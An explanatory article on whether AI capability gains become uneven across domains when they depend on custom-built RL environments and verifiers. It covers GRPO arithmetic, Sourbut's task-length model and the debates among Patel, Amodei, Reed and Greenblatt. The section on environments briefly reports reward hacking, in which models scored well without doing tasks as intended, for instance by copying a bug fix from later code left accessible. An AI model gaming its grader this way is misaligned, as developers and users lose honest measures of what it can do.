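# Whether AI progress becomes uneven when it depends on custom-built data and training environments

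## Training environments, verifiers and two meanings of uneven progress

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind AI agents, which write software or operate a computer on a person's behalf. Developers train these models in stages, and for years they improved each new model largely by adding text and computing power to the first stage. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the business for the research organisation Epoch AI, trace a change of emphasis to OpenAI's o1, which the company trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Since then developers have put growing effort into a later stage, in which a model practises on tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Somebody has to make those tasks, and while mathematics and coding have plenty, other kinds of work have few. Researchers therefore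 disagree about whether AI progress will become uneven, quick where developers have bought good tasks and slow where they have not.

### From predicting text to practising tasks

The first stage is pretraining. The model processes very large amounts of mostly existing text, split into word fragments called tokens. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token better. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens of text that people had already written for reasons unrelated to AI. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that people would need tens of thousands of years to write that much.

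*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training, the training that follows pretraining, into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. Preference tuning steers it towards answers that a learned judge rates highly. The third kind is reinforcement learning (RL) with a program as the judge, such as a test that a piece of code must pass. In RL, a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and an update strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

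RL has no ready supply of training tasks comparable to the internet's supply of text. A web page about bookkeeping can go into pretraining as it is, but to practise bookkeeping, a model needs a ledger it can change, an instruction, and a way to check whether the books balance afterwards. According to Barnett and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by RL on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. The comparison with GPT-3's text is loose, because a model attempts each problem many times and a problem isn't equivalent to a paragraph. Barnett and colleagues also work for Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks and so profits from a shortage of them. Even so, the gap between six years and the tens of thousands of years for GPT-3's text is large enough to allow for considerable imprecision.

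The stages of training have begun to overlap. In *No Second Run* (2026), a team built coding tasks with tests, had small and medium-sized models attempt them, and used the filtered records of those attempts in pretraining. The team kept 1.1 million records, averaging about 91,000 tokens each, and records from other sources brought the total to 134 billion tokens. A developer who pays for tasks can therefore use them at more than one stage.

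### Environments, tasks and verifiers

An environment is the setting in which the model acts during RL. It includes the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and the files or simulated application that determine what those actions do. A task is one objective in that setting, together with a way to score the result. The verifier, which many sources call the grader, does the scoring. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website, where the environment holds invented listings and filters, the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates, and the verifier checks the answer. One copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Most mathematics problems need no environment, since the model uses no tools. People in the industry use these terms differently,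 and the line between "environment" and "task" is fuzzy.

A verifier can be a unit test (a small program that checks whether another program behaves correctly), a reference answer, a second model judging against a written rubric, or a laboratory measurement. Verifiers are much harder to build for some kinds of work than for others. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil point out in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025) that a simple scoring script cannot determine whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. Even a test that looks sound may allow reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention models that looked up a bug fix in later versions of the same code, which the task's builder had left accessible.

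Some domains lack grounding data, which tie a model's output to what happens in the world, such as experiment results, robot recordings and records of real work. No script can establish whether a new compound dissolves in water unless somebody has measured its solubility. The wider term, bespoke data, covers all the data, tasks, environments and verifiers that people make for training in a particular domain because no ready stock exists. Barber and Denain's interviewees put prices mostly between $200 and $2,000 per task.

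### One task from start to finish

The best-documented kind of task is fixing a bug in a code repository, the folder that holds a program's source code and its history. According to *SETA* (2026), the benchmark SWE-bench set the standard form for this task, and later projects such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith built training environments from GitHub repositories on a large scale.

The builder starts from a saved version of the code that still contains the bug. Some tests fail on this version and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should keep passing. The builder writes an instruction describing the fault and packs the code and its tools into a container, a sealed package that the developer can copy so that every attempt starts from the same state. In the training system of *VerlTool* (2025), each container starts with one processor and 2 gigabytes of memory, and each attempt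 can last at most 20 minutes.

The model then issues a command, perhaps to list the files or run a test, receives the output, and issues the next command, until it submits a changed version of the code or runs out of time. Its output is partly random, so attempts at the same problem differ, and RL depends on those differences. *SWE-World* (2026) sampled 128 attempts before each update, four at each of 32 problems, and saved effort by having another model predict the test results instead of running the tests.

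When an attempt ends, the verifier scores it. Under the basic rule in *SWE-Master* (2026), the score is 1 if both groups of tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a repair that fixes the bug but breaks something else earns nothing. *SWE-Master* also excluded tasks whose container failed to start, so that a hardware fault would not count as the model's mistake.

The last step turns scores into an update. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers introduced in DeepSeek's work on mathematics in 2024. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

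advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of passing attempts more likely and those of failing attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. Rarer successes therefore have more influence on the update. The formula also gives a lucky guess that passes the same advantage as good reasoning, a weakness that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) examines in detail.

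If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this in general, and an experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports it. The experiment used only 190 mathematics problems for training, all of which a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The learning signal vanished, and what remained of the update came mainly from a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting version.

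Between the extremes, the signal varies smoothly with the pass rate. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of the update to the weights is at most a multiple of the standard deviation of the scores. When scores are either 0 or 1, the standard deviation peaks at 0.5 when half the attempts pass, and falls to 0.3 at a pass rate of 10% and 0.14 at 2%. The actual update can be smaller than this limit, and a large update isn't necessarily useful.

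Task builders aim for the productive range. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The number of attempts matters a great deal when the pass rate is low. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 8% in four attempts and about 73% in 64.

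*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways around the dead zones, including DAPO, which detects groups with identical scores and samples again, and a method that extracts a signal from how uncertain the model was at each token. Developers can also skip RL and train the model to imitate a correct solution, which takes only one good example. These methods reduce the problem, but a model still learns little from RL on a task far beyond its ability.

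As a model improves, it starts to pass some training tasks every time. It learns nothing more from those tasks, so someone must supply harder ones. If the model fails every available task in a domain, it may make no progress there for a long time, then improve quickly once better pretraining or practice in other domains lets it succeed occasionally. Builders try to prevent this stall by supplying tasks of graded difficulty, so that mastering the easier ones helps the model start passing the ones it always failed.

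### Uneven across domains, uneven over time

Progress is uneven across domains when ability is improving much faster in some kinds of work than in others. It is uneven over time when ability within one domain stalls and jumps instead of rising steadily. Either can occur without the other, and an average over many domains can hide both.

Suppose coding, bookkeeping and chemistry each have a score out of 100. In case A, a developer buys good training data for one domain each year, and that domain's score rises by 30 points. In case B, coding gains 20 points every year, bookkeeping gains 10 and chemistry gains none.

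| Case | Domain | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coding | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | Bookkeeping | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| A | Chemistry | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| A | **Average** | **20** | **30** | **40** | **50** |
| B | Coding | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| B | Bookkeeping | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| B | Chemistry | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | **Average** | **20** | **30** | **40** | **50** |

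In both cases, the average rises in the same straight line, by 10 points a year. In case A, no domain improves by 10 points in any year, yet all of them are at the same level after three years. In case B, every domain follows a straight line, and the gap between them keeps widening. A chemist who planned by the average would make a different mistake in each case.

Gaps between a real model's abilities are harder to interpret than this, because scores of 60% on one benchmark and 20% on another may only mean that the second benchmark is harder. How the model ranks against its rivals on each benchmark is a better guide. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its 375B-A23B model ranks first or second among openly available models on most coding and agent benchmarks and beats a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on some. On two benchmarks of expert scientific reasoning, it scores well below the leaders.

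Much of the argument about trends relies on two summary measures. One is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons across all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude.

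The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that each model has a single ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The time horizon therefore mostly measures one family of domains, while the ECI is a kind of average over many. Epoch AI also computes the index for separate domains. In one example it gives, a model with a general score of 155 performs in mathematics like a typical model with a score of 160.

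### Deep and contingent worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, researcher Greg Burnham finds that a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across dozens of different tests, and he offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because developers do all of that work to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

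Benchmark results therefore look roughly the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in the amount of transfer, which is improvement in domains that the training did not cover. If a developer ran short of money and stopped buying chemistry tasks, its models would still improve at chemistry in the deep world, along with everything else. In the contingent world they would stop improving at chemistry, and a smooth average would depend on developers continuing to pay for tasks in every domain.

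The history of AI has examples of each pattern. Besiroglu and colleagues contrast AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's DeepMind presented in 2017, with GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and produce code. They attribute the difference mainly to training data, which was Go games for AlphaGo Zero and natural language for GPT-3.

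The contrast between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 is good evidence that computing power alone does not produce breadth. It is weaker evidence about present-day RL, because the two systems differed in learning method as well as data, and neither needed custom-built tasks. The rules of Go supply a complete environment and a perfect verifier, and GPT-3's training text already existed. A current model starts with the breadth of a GPT-3 and then practises somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did, so the precedent could suggest either broad or narrow progress.

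There are three views in the debate about what happens next. On the domain-by-domain view, gains come mainly where someone has bought custom data, and progress follows spending and ease of verification, much as in Burnham's contingent world. Ryan Greenblatt defends the steady-trend view in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He argues that better environments are one of the many hard-won advances that already make up the observed trend, so they are no reason to expect a departure from it. His claim is about the overall pace, and it could hold even if individual domains advanced irregularly. Barnett and colleagues take the broad-transfer view. They concede that the abilities RL produces today generalise poorly, but they predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

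## The case that each domain must be paid for separately

Several writers have argued for parts of the domain-by-domain view. Put together, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. For many kinds of work, developers have little ready-made data to train on.
2. Models do well at work that resembles what they saw in training.
3. Training in one domain helps little in distant ones.
4. Bespoke data cost far more in some domains than in others.
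5. Gains will therefore follow spending and ease of verification.

### Records of work and writing about work

Programmers have left a much fuller record of their work than people in most professions. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra counts 28 million public code repositories, with more than a billion commits (saved changes) and 500 million merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) each year. These records include mistakes, discussions and fixes as well as finished programs. Mathematical data was harder to find, but the Qwen2.5-Math team still gathered up to a trillion tokens, some of them synthetic.

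For most other work, the internet holds writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, it is easy to find advice on raising money for a company but hard to find a step-by-step record of someone doing it. Reed's test case is Dominion, a popular board game with plenty of published strategy advice. He says Claude writes well about the game but isn't great at playing it. One board game is weak evidence, and Reed admits that his wider claim about missing data is partly a guess.

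It is less clear that pretraining as a whole has stopped producing gains. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and developers made little progress in scaling it afterwards. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that pretraining was still producing gains in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) also describe continuing improvements to pretraining in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, although they credit RL with the major advances. Better pretraining can get more out of existing text, but it can't recover steps that nobody wrote down. The premise therefore holds better for particular activities than for text in general.

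Developers can also have a model generate the missing data. Von Werra thinks this works if the model has reliable facts to start from and somebody can check the result. When he asked Claude for short stories about a historic event, three of the four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria, and he expects a model to invent details about more obscure events unless the prompt includes something like an encyclopedia article. For checking results, he gives the example of a test suite that shows whether a bug fix works. Domains that already have good sources or good tests meet these conditions more easily, so synthetic data could widen the gap between domains.

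### Why models became good at coding

Von Werra traces models' strengths to the data that developers had at the time. Early language models could produce recipes, gift ideas and summaries of news articles, all of which are plentiful online, but they failed at coding, mathematics and basic reasoning. They improved at coding, and then at mathematics, as developers gathered and cleaned data for each. He attributes some of the improvement in mathematics to larger models but most of it to the data. Reed gives the example of law, where a model can outscore Stanford graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise as a lawyer.

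The trouble with coding as evidence is that it differs from other work in several ways at once. It has abundant data and cheap automatic tests. Reed adds that the work itself consists of text, so a model that predicts code well is already doing part of a programmer's job. Patel offered a further explanation in the interview, that a codebase serves as a written memory of the project, an advantage he thinks other work lacks. Amodei answered that a model can then learn from reading the codebase what a new employee might take six months to absorb. Each explanation leads to a different expectation for a field such as bookkeeping:

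| If coding advanced because of | Bookkeeping should advance when |
|---|---|
| the volume of public data | developers collect or buy enough bookkeeping records |
| cheap automatic tests | someone builds a reliable verifier for bookkeeping |
| work that consists of text | software presents the whole job to the model as text |
| a written memory of the project | firms write down how they keep their books |

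The domain-by-domain view is right only if one of the top two explanations is the main one. If either of the others is right, a firm could improve a model's bookkeeping by reorganising its own files, and no developer would have to pay for training. Coding has all four advantages, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed.

### How far training carries over

Von Werra sees no notable signs of generalisation in seven years of scaling language models. When Reed wrote, AI companies had been expanding RL for well over a year, and he thinks they would have shown convincing evidence of broad transfer if they had any. His suspicion is reasonable, but these companies keep most of their training results secret, so their silence is weaker evidence than a university laboratory's would be.

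Amodei gives the opposite account. He recalls that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, and that broad ability appeared only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of the internet. He expects RL to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks with a clear verifier to tasks without one, but he gave no measurements, and he runs a company that sells the models. He put the chance of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Most of his fundamental uncertainty concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, and this doubt is close to Reed's position. Controlled experiments on transfer are better evidence than either man's impressions.

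### Why some domains cost more

Science is von Werra's main example of an expensive gap. Scientific papers are easy to obtain, but they mostly report results and leave out how the researchers designed the experiment, why earlier attempts failed and how they discussed puzzling measurements. A model can't simply generate this material as it can mathematics problems, because a computer can check a proof, but checking a claim about a chemical often requires running the experiment. Von Werra thinks structured experiment logs, simulations and tools that record research as it happens could close the gap, but he expects science to lag until somebody builds them.

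A domain can also be expensive because it contains many small tasks, even if each one is easy. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train for it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so the training might be useful only there, and her next small task would need more training. Robotics is similar. People learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, yet developers have to collect recordings from a thousand different homes to teach a model to fold laundry.

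Copying other models reduces the total cost. Von Werra points out that a developer can cheaply gain much of a better model's ability by training on its output, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek gave small models the reasoning skills of R1 by training them on R1's written solutions. If one company pays for good chemistry data, its competitors may get much of the benefit as soon as they can query its model. Distillation spreads an ability between companies, but not from chemistry to law. It may also discourage companies from buying the data in the first place, since the buyer can't keep its advantage for long unless it keeps the model private.

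Where developers spend depends on demand as well as cost. They will pay for an expensive legal verifier if legal work brings in enough revenue, and the cost of building one may fall.

### Sourbut's model of task length

Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, gives the argument a mathematical form. He starts from an idea of the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent's chance of failure compounds as a task gets longer. Suppose a task consists of n subtasks and the agent fails each one with probability h. It completes the task only if it gets through all of them:

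success rate = (1 − h)^n

Setting the success rate to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

50% length = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − h) ≈ 0.69 ÷ h

If an agent has a 2% chance of failing each subtask (h = 2%), it completes half of tasks with about 34 subtasks, 82% of tasks with 10, and 13% of tasks with 100. Halving h to 1% doubles the 50% length to about 69 subtasks. In this model, the steady exponential growth in METR's time horizons would mean that h has been shrinking by a constant percentage each year. The hours a skilled person needs for a task are only a rough stand-in for its number of subtasks.

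Sourbut interprets h as the share of subtasks in a domain that the agent can't yet do. He is unsure why it falls. His best guess is that an agent rarely goes far wrong on a subtask when it has seen many similar ones, and often gets stuck when it has seen only one or two that are vaguely similar. Developers have increased their training data exponentially while h has fallen exponentially, and two exponential trends together imply a power law:

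h = c × D^(−a), so 50% length ≈ (0.69 ÷ c) × D^a

Here D is the amount of relevant data, and c and a are constants. Sourbut compares the step to replacing Moore's law, under which chips improve over time, with Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls as manufacturers make more of it. A forecast can then account for changes in the input.

Developers can produce more data for coding and mathematics by having models practise, but practice uses computing power. He estimates that this computing power has recently grown by a factor of perhaps 10 a year, and he expects growth to slow soon, possibly to a factor of about 4 a year during 2026. Once developers have bought most of the available chips, growth would fall to a factor of about 1.5 a year, the rate at which hardware improves.

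The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose relevant data grow in step with this computing, and that task length grows 8 times a year while data grow 10 times a year. The exponent a is then log 8 ÷ log 10, or about 0.9, and slower growth in data has these effects:

| Yearly growth of relevant data | Yearly growth of task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8 times | 4 months |
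| 4 times | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 23 months |

In May 2026, Sourbut predicted that time horizons would grow less steeply "quite soon", but he gave no doubling times. He says the prediction makes him nervous because so many people have wrongly announced that AI progress was about to stall. There has been little time to test it so far.

The same formula produces both kinds of unevenness. Suppose three domains share the exponent of 0.9 and all start with a 50% length of one hour:

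| Domain | Relevant data | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | grow 4 times every year | 1 hour | 3.5 hours | 12 hours | 43 hours |
| Laboratory biology | grow 1.5 times every year | 1 hour | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 3 hours |
| Bookkeeping | do not grow until a purchase in year 3 multiplies them by 100 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 64 hours |

Coding pulls away from biology, although both improve smoothly. Bookkeeping stalls for two years and then jumps past both. The formula depends on ratios, and neglected domains start from very little, so a hundredfold increase takes relatively few new tasks. Going from 100 bookkeeping tasks to 10,000 takes 9,900 new ones, while multiplying a million coding tasks by the same factor would take 99 million. If the formula is right, a neglected domain can catch up quite cheaply once someone decides to pay and can build a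 verifier for it.

Sourbut concludes that practice in software, cybersecurity and mathematics very likely won't help much with medical discovery, intelligence analysis or handling objects with robots. The formula alone doesn't support this, because a much larger domain can contribute a lot to a smaller one even if it is only slightly relevant. Suppose 1,000 coding tasks teach a model as much about biology as one biology task does, and a developer starts with 100,000 coding tasks and 1,000 biology tasks. After three years at the growth rates in the table, coding would contribute the equivalent of 6,400 biology tasks, compared with 3,375 actual ones. The 50% length in biology would reach about seven hours instead of three. This assumes that coding keeps teaching the model new lessons that help in biology, which may be false, since a general habit such as checking one's work may need learning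 only once. Sourbut's conclusion holds only if there are very few such lessons or they run out early.

### Weak points of the model

Relevant data are hard to measure. Token counts were a crude but usable measure when developers trained mostly on internet text. As Sourbut acknowledges, developers now also train on tasks selected for a purpose, and one such task may improve a model far more than a web page of the same length. Without an independent measure of D, the explanation risks becoming circular, because the evidence that chemistry lacks relevant data would be that models perform poorly in chemistry.

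The exponent may also differ by domain. If it were 0.3 in biology, fourfold growth in data a year would double task length every 20 months instead of every 6.6. The same spending would then produce more progress in some domains than in others, and a company could not tell in advance how much progress a purchase would bring.

A model that reasons for longer at run time succeeds more often without new training data. Sourbut suspects that extra reasoning helps on borderline subtasks, where the agent already has a small chance of success. His formula leaves this effect out, which affects the forecast. If longer reasoning accounted for a doubling within the illustration's eightfold yearly growth, data would account for only the remaining fourfold increase, and the exponent would be 0.6. If data grew fourfold a year and reasoning gave no further help, the doubling time would then be about 10 months.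 Continued growth in reasoning would shorten that time.

There is also evidence against a constant failure rate. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by one of the researchers behind METR's time-horizon paper, reports that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. It also reports that models' time horizons differ between domains, which simple versions of the theory can't explain. Sourbut's version allows for this by giving each domain its own h, which someone then has to measure. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk about related models, describes a model that accounted for the similarities between AI systems but left correlations between tasks unexplained.

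*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different formula that fits the data about as well as Sourbut's. It treats an attempt as a contest between agent and task, and predicts the result much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. In the standard form of such a model, an agent with a one-hour time horizon has a 1 in 25 chance of completing a 24-hour task, whereas Sourbut's formula gives about 1 in 17 million. For a two-hour task the predictions are much closer, at 33% and 25% respectively. Since both formulas fit, the fit isn't good evidence that a task is a chain of subtasks. Nor does it support Sourbut's inference that models have no unusual ability to generalise, because an agent that generalised very well would still have some failure rate.

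Sourbut's forecast of slower growth could still hold despite these objections, because it depends mainly on the power law between data and task length. That law is the part of his argument with the least direct evidence. He infers it from two upward trends over the same years, when many other things were also changing.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel finds it confusing that companies expecting general AI soon are also paying for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argues, there is no point in building in these skills beforehand. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't close. He takes AGI to mean the ability to automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He argues that employers value people because people pick up hundreds of small, changing tasks without anyone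 setting up a training process for each.

Some of Patel's opponents reply that companies need only train an AI researcher, and millions of copies of it could then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel thinks it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. But a company can buy coding environments to advance its research and office environments to earn revenue. The office environments may earn back their cost within a year or two even if a better learner then makes them obsolete, so buying them is weak evidence of when a company expects AGI.

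Another reply is that training a model once is cheaper than having every copy learn the same skill separately. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company, and that developers can't build that part into the model because they never see it.

In the interview, Patel asked Amodei why companies were teaching models to use particular programs such as Slack if models that learn on the fly were already emerging. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, and that it doesn't use environments to cover every skill. He said it wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did from varied text. On his account, environments are a way to produce a flexible learner rather than a substitute for one.

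Amodei also thinks that models may not need to learn on the job as people do. A model can take in and adapt to about a million tokens at once, which he compares to days or weeks of human reading. He expects this, combined with broad training, to provide most of what on-the-job learning would. Patel's counterexample is his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He says a language model might rate seven out of ten at choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't help it improve as he would an employee. Patel also noted reports that models get worse at using very long inputs, which Amodei described as an engineering problem.

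The two sides also disagree about how soon models will be able to keep learning after release, which researchers call continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic has some evidence the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expects early versions in 2026 and human-level learning only after another 5 to 10 years of progress. This gradual forecast weakens his own dilemma, because a model that learns slowly on the job would still benefit from knowing Excel in advance, just as a trained accountant settles into a new firm faster than a beginner. The dilemma is strongest as an argument against the idea that developers could automate whole jobs just by adding more skills in advance.

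### Why automating AI research might not help

Some forecasters expect unevenness to end once AI systems can do AI research, because the automated researchers could improve their successors at everything else. Reed disputes this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that a system improving itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would seem to approach superintelligence, but its gains would not carry over to the outside world. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If coding verifiers are that unreliable, verifiers for running a restaurant or winning an election would presumably be worse. But a verifier that is sometimes wrong still provides a usable signal, so the figure is stronger evidence that training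 against such verifiers would be wasteful than that it would fail.

The usual reply to Reed is that automated researchers would find ways to learn from far less data. He answers that for most tasks the data don't exist, and that a model can't learn from nothing, however efficient it is. This is true of a model that is never put to work in the domain. But a person can start an unfamiliar job with no records of it and often be useful within months. If automated researchers produced a model that learned as quickly, a lack of data in a domain might hold it back for months instead of years.

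Reed doubts that they could produce such a model in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Mathematics, programming and games already supply many problems, but a method that does well on those may not transfer to a hospital.

Reed is equally sceptical of simulation. He argues that researchers can't score a simulated task they don't yet understand, and that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers want a product until someone offers it to them, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The argument is strong for sales, politics and management but weaker where physical laws determine the result, as in much of engineering. Simulations are also among the tools von Werra hopes will help science. Reed's reasoning therefore suggests that automated research would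 help some domains much more than others.

One reader of Reed's essay questioned his assumption that generalisation improves smoothly with more data. Some models suddenly begin to generalise after long training, an effect called grokking, and nobody knows how much training a general-purpose model would need to do the same. The reader also suggested that industries where AI is easy to introduce, perhaps including online business software, could supply enough varied data at low cost. Sourbut expects automated research to speed up AI development only modestly, but says the best case for a rapid general advance is that automated research would also speed up the collection of varied data.

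Reed thinks the missing data will come mainly from using AI throughout the economy. Organisations that hold detailed records of real work would then have more bargaining power than they realise. An AI company that couldn't buy such records might enter the industry itself, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks AI companies may end up taking over industries one at a time. If so, the order they chose would help determine in which kinds of work AI advanced first.

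## The case that new environments are already part of the steady trend

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that AI companies buy environments and that their models improve as a result, but he doesn't expect this to change the pace of progress. In a September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, he responded to the hope that capabilities would leap once companies got hold of good environments. On this view, RL had produced less than it could because companies had trained on crude ones. He argued that companies had been acquiring better environments all along, and that these explained a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He therefore considers further improvements "priced in", meaning that he expects them to continue the trend but not to lift progress above it.

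Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to AI progress in general. Each advance looks big enough to the people working on it to push progress above the trend, but the trend itself depends on a steady supply of such advances. If nobody had a promising idea, Greenblatt would take that as a sign of a coming slowdown. He thinks the supply has kept up because companies have increased their total effort exponentially.

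Greenblatt accepts that the trend may not continue, since advances could run out or the curve could flatten or steepen. He also accepts that perhaps two breakthroughs in the last 20 years or so have massively broken the trend. One was deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet. The other, which he is less sure of, was the expansion of pretraining that began with GPT-1. He thinks RL and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably pushed 2025 somewhat above trend, but by less than those breakthroughs did.

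Two breaks in 20 years suggest about one per decade, though he would also accept a rate of one in 20 years or one in seven. If breaks occur at random, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 26% at his main rate, 14% at the lowest and 35% at the highest. "Priced in" therefore describes the most likely outcome, and a break is still quite possible. One of his readers pointed out that both past breaks depended on hardware, first on graphics processors and then on money to link thousands of them together. If that pattern holds, better environments are unlikely to cause the next break, but two cases are too few to establish it.

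### Objections and replies

Greenblatt argues that even if companies began to take the quality of environments seriously only recently, the benefit missing from the earlier trend may be small, because the extra effort has to be taken from other work. If a company moves engineers to environments from work that was almost as productive, it gains little. Companies were also already shifting their priorities in this way while the trend formed. He concedes that progress would exceed the trend if environments were a far better use of resources than anything else and companies had neglected them, but he saw no good public evidence for this.

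His reply assumes that companies divide their effort reasonably well. One reader doubted that this efficient-markets argument applies to companies short of people and of chances to test ideas, since they could leave a much better option unused for some time. Another reader expected companies to need about two years to do RL well, based on how long competitors took to match OpenAI's early chatbots. That would put the benefit in 2026 or 2027.

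Models might also start building good environments for themselves. Greenblatt expects them to help human builders long before they can work mostly alone, so the effect on progress should grow gradually. In 2025, he guessed that models were about three years away from building environments mostly on their own.

Greenblatt also answers the objection that companies have been botching their largest training runs and will leap ahead once they stop. He thinks they will always botch some, because each run uses more computing power than the last, often on new equipment, and a company gets only one or a few attempts at the largest scale. He adds that a company that can't get its largest run to work could train at a quarter of the size until it has solved the problem, so fixing the mistakes should be worth no more than a fourfold increase in computing power, which he equates with about half a year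 of progress.

The last objection concerns better ways of checking answers. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the result was rumoured to come from a major advance in verification. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering, the field he considers most important to track. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same method. Greenblatt acknowledged that better verification could narrow the gap between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. That would make progress more even across domains but hardly change the software trend.

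### How separate jumps add up to a line

Greenblatt gives no formula, but simple arithmetic shows when his argument works. Suppose that a domain jumps by a fixed amount whenever a new environment for it arrives, and that arrivals are independent of one another and average n a year. The number of arrivals in a year then has a standard deviation of √n, so total progress typically varies by this fraction of its average:

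variation = √n ÷ n = 1 ÷ √n

| Average arrivals a year | Typical variation in yearly progress | Chance of a year with less than half the average progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 25 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | Almost zero |

A graph of total progress looks like a line with slight wobbles when there are 100 arrivals a year. If there are only four, progress varies so much from year to year that an observer would need many years of data to notice a change in the underlying rate.

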